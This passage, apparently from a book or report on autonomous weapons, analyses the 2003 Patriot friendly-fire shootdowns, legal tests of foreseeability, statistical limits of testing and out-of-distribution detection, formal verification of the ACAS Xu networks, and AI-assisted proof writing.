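The Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, the Patriot's computer recognised these missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply from an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, a device that answers a coded radio signal. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

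Early on 23 March, local time, the Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, and its flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's computer sent the IFF signal and got no reply. The battery's crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and fired.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, though a complete power failure would presumably have stopped the Tornado from replying in that mode too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly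 and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The board says they had about a minute to decide, but John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had led the Army's study of the crews' performance, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007).

### An F/A-18 and a missile that did not exist

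After the Tornado shootdown, some units put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, near Karbala, a battalion officer saw a ballistic missile track and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the officer only wanted to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to radar interference. When the interceptor's own seeker switched on, it detected Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18.

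US Central Command (CENTCOM) gave a different account. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), CENTCOM said in its summary that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and that the centre ordered the launch. Each report increased confidence in the others, but similar radars running the same software can share an error, so their agreement is weak evidence. Riggs reports in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators may never settle which account is right.

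Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, also describes a battery about 100 miles further back. Its screen showed the other F/A-18 in the pair as a missile, and the battery had orders to launch. Its officers had more time, examined the flight data and held fire. This part relies on unnamed sources, but it suggests that a crew with enough time could find the information needed to avoid the mistake.

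The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The Patriots almost certainly hit all nine, but two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The system was designed for heavy missile attacks, and with so few missiles among so many friendly flights, it showed the base-rate effect described earlier for target recognisers.

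### What was known, knowable and unknown

| Cause | Who knew or could have found out | Before the shootdown |
|---|---|---|
| The software sometimes classified aircraft as missiles | Testers had seen it in operational tests | Known |
| The encrypted IFF mode performed badly | Participants had seen it in many exercises | Known |
| False missile tracks appeared on Patriot radars | Crews in Jordan and Kuwait had seen them but could not explain them | Symptom known, cause unknown |
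| A descending Tornado met the missile criteria | Engineers could have run recorded flights through the software | Knowable |
| The cockpit did not show some IFF power failures | Technicians could have cut each power supply in turn | Knowable |
| Crews could not reliably catch the software's mistakes | Testers could have measured it | Knowable |
| Launchers in automatic mode fired as soon as they were ready | The battalion could have rehearsed the order | Knowable |
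| This Tornado's IFF would fail on this flight | Nobody | Unknown |
| An interceptor chasing a false track would meet an F/A-18 | Nobody | Unknown |

Most of the problems listed as "known" were not known to the people who needed the information. Hawley reported in 2007 that information about misclassification never reached the crews' training. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors, but nobody tested that assumption. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the IFF problem had never led to a robust fix.

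It is harder to say whether the false tracks were foreseeable. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes them to several radars working close together and following the same aircraft. It considers this interaction relatively unpredictable and hard to discover during development. That is a fair defence of the engineers but a weaker one of commanders in April, because Riggs had watched false tracks appear in Kuwait before the invasion. A contractor there could not reproduce them for training, but commanders could have warned pilots about them without understanding the cause.

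Hawley says the shootdowns did not surprise him, because he had warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own foresight, and a general warning about overtrusting automation can seem more specific after an accident. The test results are stronger evidence, because they concerned the Patriot itself and this type of error.

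Most of the table would still apply if Patriot had used a learned classifier. Nobody could have read the classifier's criteria on paper, but engineers could still have run recorded flights through it, and the other checks do not depend on how the software works.

### The reasonably well-informed person

The shootdowns broke none of the four treaty provisions discussed at the start, because none of them protects an army's own aircraft. The legal question becomes serious if the aircraft is civilian. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread the data on their screens and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

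The standard test of foresight comes from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which in December 2003 convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. The test is partly objective, since a commander cannot escape it by ignoring an available report. But commanders are not presumed to know what only a test engineer knew.

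Lawyers often add that an honest and reasonable mistake of fact is not a breach. In criminal cases, even an unreasonable mistake may be a defense if it is honest, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and the mistake can show that the accused had neither. It is less settled whether a mistake also excuses a state. In a 2023 strike, US forces misidentified an al-Qaeda target and killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto. A CENTCOM investigation concluded that the strike complied with the law of armed conflict, but many of the findings are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the mistake was reasonable.

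Article 57 adds the duty to take feasible precautions. When the United Kingdom joined the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. What is feasible therefore depends on who is deciding and how long they have. The crew that shot down the Tornado had at most a minute. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports CENTCOM's finding that they fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules. If the aircraft had been an airliner, they would have had a good claim to a reasonable mistake. The people who set the criteria, planned the return routes and wrote the training would have had a much weaker claim, because they had months to decide and had the test results.

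Precautions also have military drawbacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask. No more missiles came, so the delay did no harm. A later and less drastic modification called Weapon Safe, described in the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), requires the operator's consent to each engagement. It could presumably have been in place before the war.

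### Is it foresight to know that something will fail?

In the UNIDIR report *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argued that autonomous systems are liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Battlefields vary more than any set of training and test data, and enemies interfere with what the sensors receive. In a statement released by UNIDIR (2021), he said that autonomous systems are unique in failing this way. His argument underlies the paradox about responsibility discussed under loitering munitions.

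Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates the difficulty of foreseeing failures. Soldiers can watch for a camera mistaking trees for people if tests have revealed that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, and no test included radiators, the soldiers have no reason to doubt the machine until it has fired.

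One reply is that whether people can anticipate a failure depends on how they describe it. Tests had found that the Patriot's computer would take some friendly aircraft for missiles, though nobody could have predicted that this particular Tornado would lose its IFF that night. Similarly, a tester who knows that a sensor responds to heat can list warm objects, even though nobody may have thought of radiators beforehand. The description must still be narrow enough to act on, as the known classes of wrong goals in game-playing agents are.

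Five years earlier, Scharre (2016) had drawn a related distinction in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* between failures that operators anticipate and can allow for, and unanticipated ones that can put a system out of control. He also held that complex systems inevitably fail over a long enough time. He therefore considered how much damage a weapon could do before a person could correct it. This can be estimated without knowing what will go wrong, so the estimate can still be made for Holland Michel's unknown failures.

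A commander who knows only that some failure will occur cannot judge proportionality, because without knowing how often harm will occur or how large it will be, the commander has nothing to weigh against the military advantage. But that knowledge is enough to trigger the duty of precaution. As with the launcher drone, "nobody could have anticipated this failure" is a good defence only for someone who had tested the weapon properly and limited what it could hit. Nobody may then be accountable for the particular error, as the paradox suggests, but the law already accepts this for other weapons, such as a shell with a hidden defect.

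### What a clean test record proves

Testing can put an upper bound on a weapon's failure rate. Suppose testers had shown the Patriot 3,000 friendly aircraft and it had classified all of them correctly. By the calculation in the first section, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. Over 41,000 friendly flights, with one decision each, an error rate at that bound would produce about 41 errors.

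| Trials without an error | Upper bound on error rate | Errors it allows over 41,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 61,500 | 1 in 20,500 | 2 |
| 1,230,000 | 1 in 410,000 | 0.1 |

One decision per flight is a low estimate. The Defense Science Board noted that about 60 Patriot units were observing the same airspace, so there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If every unit had judged every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million decisions, and the same bound would allow 2,460 errors. Many of those decisions would not be independent, because neighbouring batteries can make the same mistake about the same aircraft.

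The bound is an upper limit, not a forecast. If testers began by treating every error rate as equally likely, then after 3,000 trials without an error their average estimate of the rate would be 1/3,002, or about 14 errors over the campaign. The treaty does not specify whether a commander should treat the 14 errors or the 41 as the harm that "may be expected".

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. At that rate, the chance of no such error in 3,000 trials is (1 − 1/20,500)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent, so a test programme of that size would probably have passed a system that went on to kill three airmen. The Army's operational tests did reveal misclassification, presumably because it was much more common than wrong launches, or because the tests included difficult cases. Testers learn more about rare accidents by counting the more common errors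 that lead to them.

This holds only if the test conditions match the war. Suppose every aircraft in the 3,000 trials had a working transponder, but 1 per cent of the wartime flights did not, and the software misclassified a tenth of those as missiles. It would have misclassified 41 of the 410 aircraft without working transponders, and a million more trials with working transponders would not have revealed the problem.

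### Methods for estimating ignorance

A learned system could in principle warn its user when conditions no longer match those it was trained on. To do so, it would need to estimate its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. The uncertainty of a fair coin toss is different, because earlier tosses don't help predict the next one.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Suppose four networks judge whether a track is a missile. If each gives a probability of 50 per cent, they agree that the signal is ambiguous. If two are certain that it is a missile and two that it is an aircraft, the average is again 50 per cent, but the training data evidently did not settle the question. Let H measure the uncertainty of a set of probabilities in bits, and let p̄ be the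 average of the networks' probabilities pₘ. The disagreement is

H(p̄) − average of H(pₘ),

which is zero bits when all four say 50 per cent and one bit when they split.

Using an ensemble to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that its networks will give different outputs on them. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig et al., 2019) found that ensembles generally did best among the methods compared as images became more distorted, but all the methods became less reliable. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) found that a single larger network could often match an ensemble's performance on shifted data. An ensemble is also little help when its networks all rely on the same misleading cue. If five networks all identify tanks by the ground under them, they can all give the same wrong answer with high confidence when a tank is on different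 ground.

Another approach is to score how unusual each input looks and raise an alarm above a threshold, often set so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs raise no alarm. This assumes that unfamiliar inputs look unusual to the network. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues used photographs of animals and vehicles to train networks to estimate how probable an image was. The networks rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs of the kind they had trained on. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a comparison of many such detectors, the best simple additions to a standard network easily picked out images very unlike the training data. When the unfamiliar categories resembled the known ones, as civilian lorries resemble military ones, the detectors scored the unfamiliar image higher than a familiar one only about 78 per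 cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. A developer takes, say, 999 labelled tracks that the network did not train on and scores how badly the network's output fits each track's true label. The 950th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new track, the set includes every label whose score is at or below the cutoff. If the new track comes from the same source as the others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the set contains the true label 95 per cent of the time. This works with any network, though a bad one produces large, unhelpful sets. A cautious developer could program a weapon to fire only when the set contains only "missile".

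The guarantee holds only on average across all tracks. If 3 per cent of the tracks are aircraft in a steep descent, the set could contain the right label for only 30 per cent of those and 97 per cent of the rest, and the average would still be about 95 per cent. The method also still requires extensive testing. To allow only one miss in 41,000, the developer needs at least 40,999 labelled tracks. With fewer, the set must include every label to keep the guarantee.

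Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee when the source of the data changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021) addressed this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* by adjusting the threshold in response to errors. Over a long run, their method keeps the average error near its target however the data change. But it needs the right answer after each prediction, and a Patriot crew may learn what a target was only after shooting it down.

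All three methods also need a rule for what to do when the system is uncertain. The Patriot's software had a rule of sorts, because it counted a missing IFF reply as evidence of an enemy missile. Holding fire would have saved the Tornado, but it would be the wrong default if real missiles also produced uncertain readings.

### Why no detector catches every unfamiliar input

Better engineering can improve these detectors, but no detector can catch everything. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, Q the distribution of unfamiliar ones, and B the set of inputs that raise an alarm. Then P(B) is the rate of false alarms and Q(B) is the rate of detection. Let d be the largest value of Q(S) − P(S) for any set of inputs S. Since B is one such set,

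Q(B) ≤ P(B) + d.

If the two kinds of input overlap so much that d is 0.3, a detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate can detect at most 35 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs, even if its designer knows exactly what those inputs look like. When the tank crew in the earlier example surrenders without changing anything a sensor can measure, d is zero.

A designer who does not know which unfamiliar images a system will meet has a further problem, even if familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap. Suppose a random half of a million possible images are familiar, and the detector trains on 1,000 of those. Nothing in the training images indicates which of the other 999,000 are familiar. Whatever rule the detector uses, it will on average raise the alarm at the same rate for unseen familiar images and unfamiliar ones. If it raises false alarms for 5 per cent of the unseen familiar images, it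 will detect about 5 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

Detectors work because real images are not sorted at random, and a photograph of a tank resembles other photographs of tanks. But the proof shows that their success depends on an assumption about resemblance that the training data cannot confirm. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved more general impossibility results in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* and also identified practical conditions under which detection can be learned. For a legal reviewer, a claim that a weapon "knows when it does not know" is therefore incomplete without a list of the unfamiliar inputs that testers tried. Resemblance can also mislead, as it did when the descending Tornado's flight path looked like something the software already recognised.

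### False detections in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a current comparison because US regulators require companies to report their crashes. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) classified crashes in California in 2023. In half of them, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, compared with about 30 per cent for human drivers. The self-driving cars may have braked for obstacles that were not there. Nobody knows what causes these false detections, though some evidence points to shadows and low sun. Cummings writes that there is no known way to prevent them and that the developers did not anticipate them before the cars were on real roads.

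The 50 per cent figure is a share of crashes, not a rate per mile, so it could rise because the cars had become better at avoiding other kinds of crash. Cummings also calls the false detections only "possible", since a car can be hit from behind after braking for a good reason. The data are three years old. Still, the failure closely resembles the false tracks over Iraq, because in both cases operators recognised the symptom long before anyone could explain it.

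It can be possible to predict how often a system will fail without being able to explain each failure. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Waymo was studying its own product, but the study shows how much driving such a comparison takes. The cars drove those miles on the streets where they would continue to operate, and investigators could examine each crash. An army cannot gather a similar record before a war, and the enemy has a reason to make the next war different from previous ones.

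## Formal verification of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Testing covers only the cases that testers or chance produce. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system satisfies a written property for every input in a stated set. The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a system that selects which way a drone should turn to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can specify what it must never do much more easily than for a network that processes images.

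### From a lookup table to 45 networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype of ACAS Xu. The system receives seven numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. It then gives one of five pieces of advice. "Clear of conflict" means that the drone can carry on, and the other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

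The developers had worked out the best advisories in advance and stored them in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. They worried that this was too large for certified aircraft computers, so they trained neural networks to imitate the table. They used a separate network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation. Together, the 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

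A network takes the five remaining numbers and scores each possible piece of advice, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The network has six hidden layers with 300 nodes in total and about 13,000 adjustable parameters. Each hidden node applies a function called a ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

An engineer can check every entry in a table, but a network also gives answers for points between the entries. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the calculation in the first section, even if that many independent trials produced no failures, they would show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 500,000.

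### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and built a program, Reluplex, to check them. Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder from the drone's nose and ψ the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, both in radians measured anticlockwise, and let v be speed in feet per second. Property 3 is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching:

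if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then COC > min(WL, WR, SL, SR).

COC is the score for "clear of conflict", and the other abbreviations stand for weak and strong turns. Reluplex proved that this property holds for all 42 networks it was meant to cover, in 7.8 hours total.

Property 8 concerns a single network, the one for a large vertical separation and previous advice to turn weakly left. If the intruder is behind and to the right and flying in roughly the same direction, the network should either repeat that advice or report that the conflict is over:

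if ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200, then min(COC, WL) ≤ min(WR, SL, SR).

After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input that violated the property being checked and on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Reluplex also found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks to property 2, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The developers judged this behavior acceptable because the networks had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, so the mistake was in the property. Reluplex ran out of time on property 7 and on four of the 45 networks for property 1. Checking property 1 on the other 41 took four and a half days.

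Property 3 provides only limited assurance that the drone will avoid a collision. At the speeds it covers, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart will meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways by then. Whether they collide depends mostly on advice the networks gave earlier, at distances the property does not cover. The condition ψ ≥ 3.10 also covers only half of the nearly head-on headings. Angles in the networks' inputs range from −π to π, so an intruder with a heading of −3.12 is as close to head-on as one with a heading of 3.12, but the proof does not apply to it.

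### Pushing intervals through a small network

Katz and colleagues explain their method on a network with one input x, two hidden nodes and one output:

output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The paper states that the output always equals the input x, but this is true only when x is not negative. For negative x the output is −x, so the network computes the absolute value of x.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method is to work out the lowest and highest values each node could take, one layer at a time.

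| | x from −1 to 1 | x from −1 to 0 | x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| max(0, −x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Bounds on the output | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Over the whole range, the calculation gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the property. The true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because the method treats the two nodes as independent, although they can never both be positive. In a network with many layers, this kind of error builds up until the bounds are useless.

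Splitting the range at zero removes the error. In each half, one node is always off, so the upper bound is 1 and the property holds. This is called branching. Verification programs can branch on an input, as in the table, or on whether a particular ReLU is on or off. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the standard simplex method can determine whether the property holds.

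A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no program can try them all. Reluplex avoids most of them by letting a ReLU temporarily have the wrong value and repairing it later. It branches, considering the on and off cases separately, only after it has had to repair the same ReLU five times. Katz and colleagues found that branching on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

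Newer programs reduce the need for branching by using tighter bounds. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this bound to both nodes gives an output of at most (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The x terms cancel because the linear bounds keep each node's dependence on x, which the intervals discarded. This gives the exact maximum without branching, though in larger networks the bound remains somewhat above the true maximum.

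### Why the exact problem is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate such a property is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. It is among the hardest problems in NP because a network can encode 3-SAT, a logic problem known to be that hard.

A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of n clauses. Each requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the same statements can appear, sometimes negated, in many clauses. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can check a clause by computing

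y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, and its output reaches n only if some set of inputs satisfies every clause. (The full proof needs extra nodes to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) A program that could quickly answer every question about what ReLU networks can output could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and with it every other problem in NP. No known algorithm can do this.

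The result concerns the worst case. Networks trained for a practical task are often much easier to verify than networks built to encode puzzles, which is why Reluplex could settle most of the questions it was given. But a developer cannot promise that a proof about a particular network will finish on time.

### How far the tools had come by 2026

Researchers compare their programs in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in 47, with a limit of about two minutes per question. (Some of the counterexamples may not matter, because the competition applied the first four properties to all 45 networks, including those for which Katz and colleagues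 had not intended them.)

In the main part of the competition, the best program settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent. This is remarkable progress in nine years, but it does not show that a verifier would do as well on a weapon's recogniser, because the proposers choose questions that are neither trivial nor hopeless and often simplify the networks. For example, they replaced the main part of the YOLO object detector with a much smaller network. The two vision transformers, a design that many current image models use, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

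The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, more than the radar recogniser SARATR-X, but a network's size is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. Most of the questions about images concern local robustness, which means that the network gives a chosen image x₀ the same label as every image x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than a small amount ε.

One set of questions tests whether an indoor object recogniser gives the same answer when the camera moves very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The best programs settled 99 of these 100 questions. But the 15-degree change in viewing angle that lowered the radar recognisers' accuracy by about 30 percentage points is 60,000 times larger than the 0.00025-degree rotation. There were six counterexamples even for the tiny movements, though some may be images that no real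 camera would produce, since the questions allow each pixel to vary separately.

Making a network's robustness easier to prove can also make the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained for this purpose that classified 83.5 per cent of small colour photographs correctly. The best program could prove only 66 per cent to be both correct and robust when every pixel could change by 2 steps out of 255. For changes of 8 steps, a similar network classified only 57 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, and 35 per cent could be proved both correct and robust.

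### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

The proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. With the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks, a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0. Rounding errors can reverse a decision if two scores are very close. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. In 2021 the computer scientists Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to find images that fooled a network within a range where a verifier had declared it robust.

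In the 2026 competition, organisers checked each proposed counterexample by running the network on one fixed version of the software. They note that an input very close to the boundary could still give a different result on another setup. A developer can avoid most of these differences by proving a slightly stronger property, for instance that the gap between the scores is too large for rounding errors to close. Some verifiers also track rounding errors. With either method, the developer has to know which processor the weapon will use.

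Verifiers also have bugs. One of the better ones gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Claude Code wrote Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, in two months under the direction of two researchers, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. The organisers hope eventually to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

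### Correct advice and safe flight

A more serious limit is that Katz and colleagues proved only what advice the networks give in certain situations, and left it to future work to prove that following the advice prevents collisions. Such a proof has to cover how the drone moves after each piece of advice, what the network advises next, and so on until the aircraft have passed each other.

In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran tested whether the early ACAS Xu networks would prevent collisions. They made assumptions that favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the drone followed advice at once and the intruder flew in a straight line. They still found encounters that ended in a collision. Researchers had by then spent five years proving properties of these networks, but nobody had shown that those properties together were enough to prevent collisions.

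In the table of failures to foresee, this case is both encouraging and a warning. The flaws that lead to collisions were in the networks from the day training ended, and Bak and Tran found them by calculation, without needing a drone to crash. A legal reviewer could reasonably ask whether a developer has made the same kind of calculation for a weapon's steering. The reviewer should also ask about sensor errors, because a proof that assumes the true distance is known does not cover a radar that measures it wrongly.

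### Five numbers and a million pixels

The rule "never turn towards the intruder" is easy to write as a property of ACAS Xu. When the intruder is on the left (θ is positive), neither left turn may have the lowest score. An engineer might want exceptions, since a drone sometimes has to turn towards a crossing aircraft to pass behind it, but these can also be written as conditions on the network's five inputs. Property 5, a narrow version of the rule, requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left, and Reluplex proved it for one network.

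The rule "never fire at a civilian" is worded like an ACAS Xu property but cannot be formalised in the same way. The developer would have to define the set C of all images that show a civilian, then prove that the network never chooses "fire" for any image in C. No list of upper and lower limits on pixel values describes that set. A program that could decide whether any image belongs to C would recognise civilians perfectly, and the developer would use it in the weapon instead of the network. If the developer uses another trained network to define C, the proof shows only that the two networks agree, and both may misclassify the same image, such as a bus as a tank.

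For some targets, the set C does not exist. In the earlier example of the surrendered tank crew, the same image would have to be both inside and outside C, and no verifier can resolve that contradiction.

Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from images that a person has already labelled. It is useful against an enemy who makes small changes to a picture to fool the network. If a small colour image of a vehicle is made of 3,072 numbers, and each may stay the same or go up or down by one step, the proof covers 3³⁰⁷² images, or more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰. But they all look the same to a person, and none shows the vehicle from the other side or under a net. If the network identified the vehicle by the ground beneath it, the proof could still succeed, because the ground barely changes either.

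Verification would have suited the Patriot's hand-written classification rules much better. An engineer could have used a verifier to check whether an aircraft with a failed transponder, on any normal approach to a Kuwaiti airbase, could meet the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the verifier could have returned a flight path like the Tornado's. Someone would still have had to think to include aircraft with failed transponders.

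### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a way to extend proofs beyond the network. The group included Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex. Their approach would use a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in every situation the model allows, or at least with a stated probability.

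For a weapon, the specification could then refer to people instead of pixels. The model might include where civilians are likely to be, how they appear to the sensor and how far fragments fly. The property to verify would be that the chance of killing a civilian on a mission is below, say, one in 10,000.

Some of the competition's problems already include a small world model. In one set, a trained network slants handwritten digits to imitate a change in real handwriting, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier still reads them correctly or find a counterexample. Several programs solved all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. The proofs cover only the distortions that the first network can produce.

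Critics mainly object that a proof about a model may not hold in the real world. In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody can model the physical and social world accurately enough, or measure its current state in enough detail, to get strong guarantees about the harms that matter most. Bak and Tran's work supports part of this argument. Their model had only two aircraft, yet they still had to assume perfect sensors and an intruder that never turned.

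The bound used earlier for detectors of unfamiliar inputs also applies here. If a developer proves that the chance of harm in the model is at most p, the true chance is at most p + d, where d is now the largest gap between an event's probability in the model and in reality. If p is one in 10,000 and d is one in 100, the bound is about 1 per cent, about a hundred times the proven figure. More work on the proof can reduce p but not d.

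Supporters of the proposal reply that the model can be cautious instead of exact. It can allow for every wind up to a certain strength, or any density of civilians up to a certain limit, and a monitor can switch to a safe backup when the sensors detect something the model excludes. This is a good answer for an aircraft's movements, and the Guardrails system on the X-62A works in a similar way, but it is a weaker answer for people. A model that covered every way a civilian might look or behave would probably have to treat almost any vehicle as possibly carrying a civilian, so the weapon could never fire. A less cautious model would leave out cases that the enemy has a reason to look for.

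The proposal could still improve legal review, even if nobody ever proves that a weapon will spare civilians. To write down a world model, a developer has to state assumptions about how many civilians are present and how they move. A reviewer or commander could compare those assumptions with conditions where the weapon will be used, which is impossible when the assumptions are hidden in a collection of training images.

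### Can AI write the missing proofs?

Labour used to be the main obstacle to formally verifying ordinary software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. That has changed quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the company, working with the company Theorem, had used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

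According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, for inputs of less than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Under those conditions, the programs will exit normally without crashing or misusing memory. The proofs do not establish that a library computes the right answer.

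Other projects go further in some respects. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that the code behind the Signal messaging app provides the secrecy and authentication its protocol is designed to provide. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

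People can trust such proofs without trusting the AI that wrote them, because a small program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects any that does not follow. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model "hallucinates", since the model will have to try again when the checker rejects its proof. Nobody needs to read the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof that the agents wrote for Signal.

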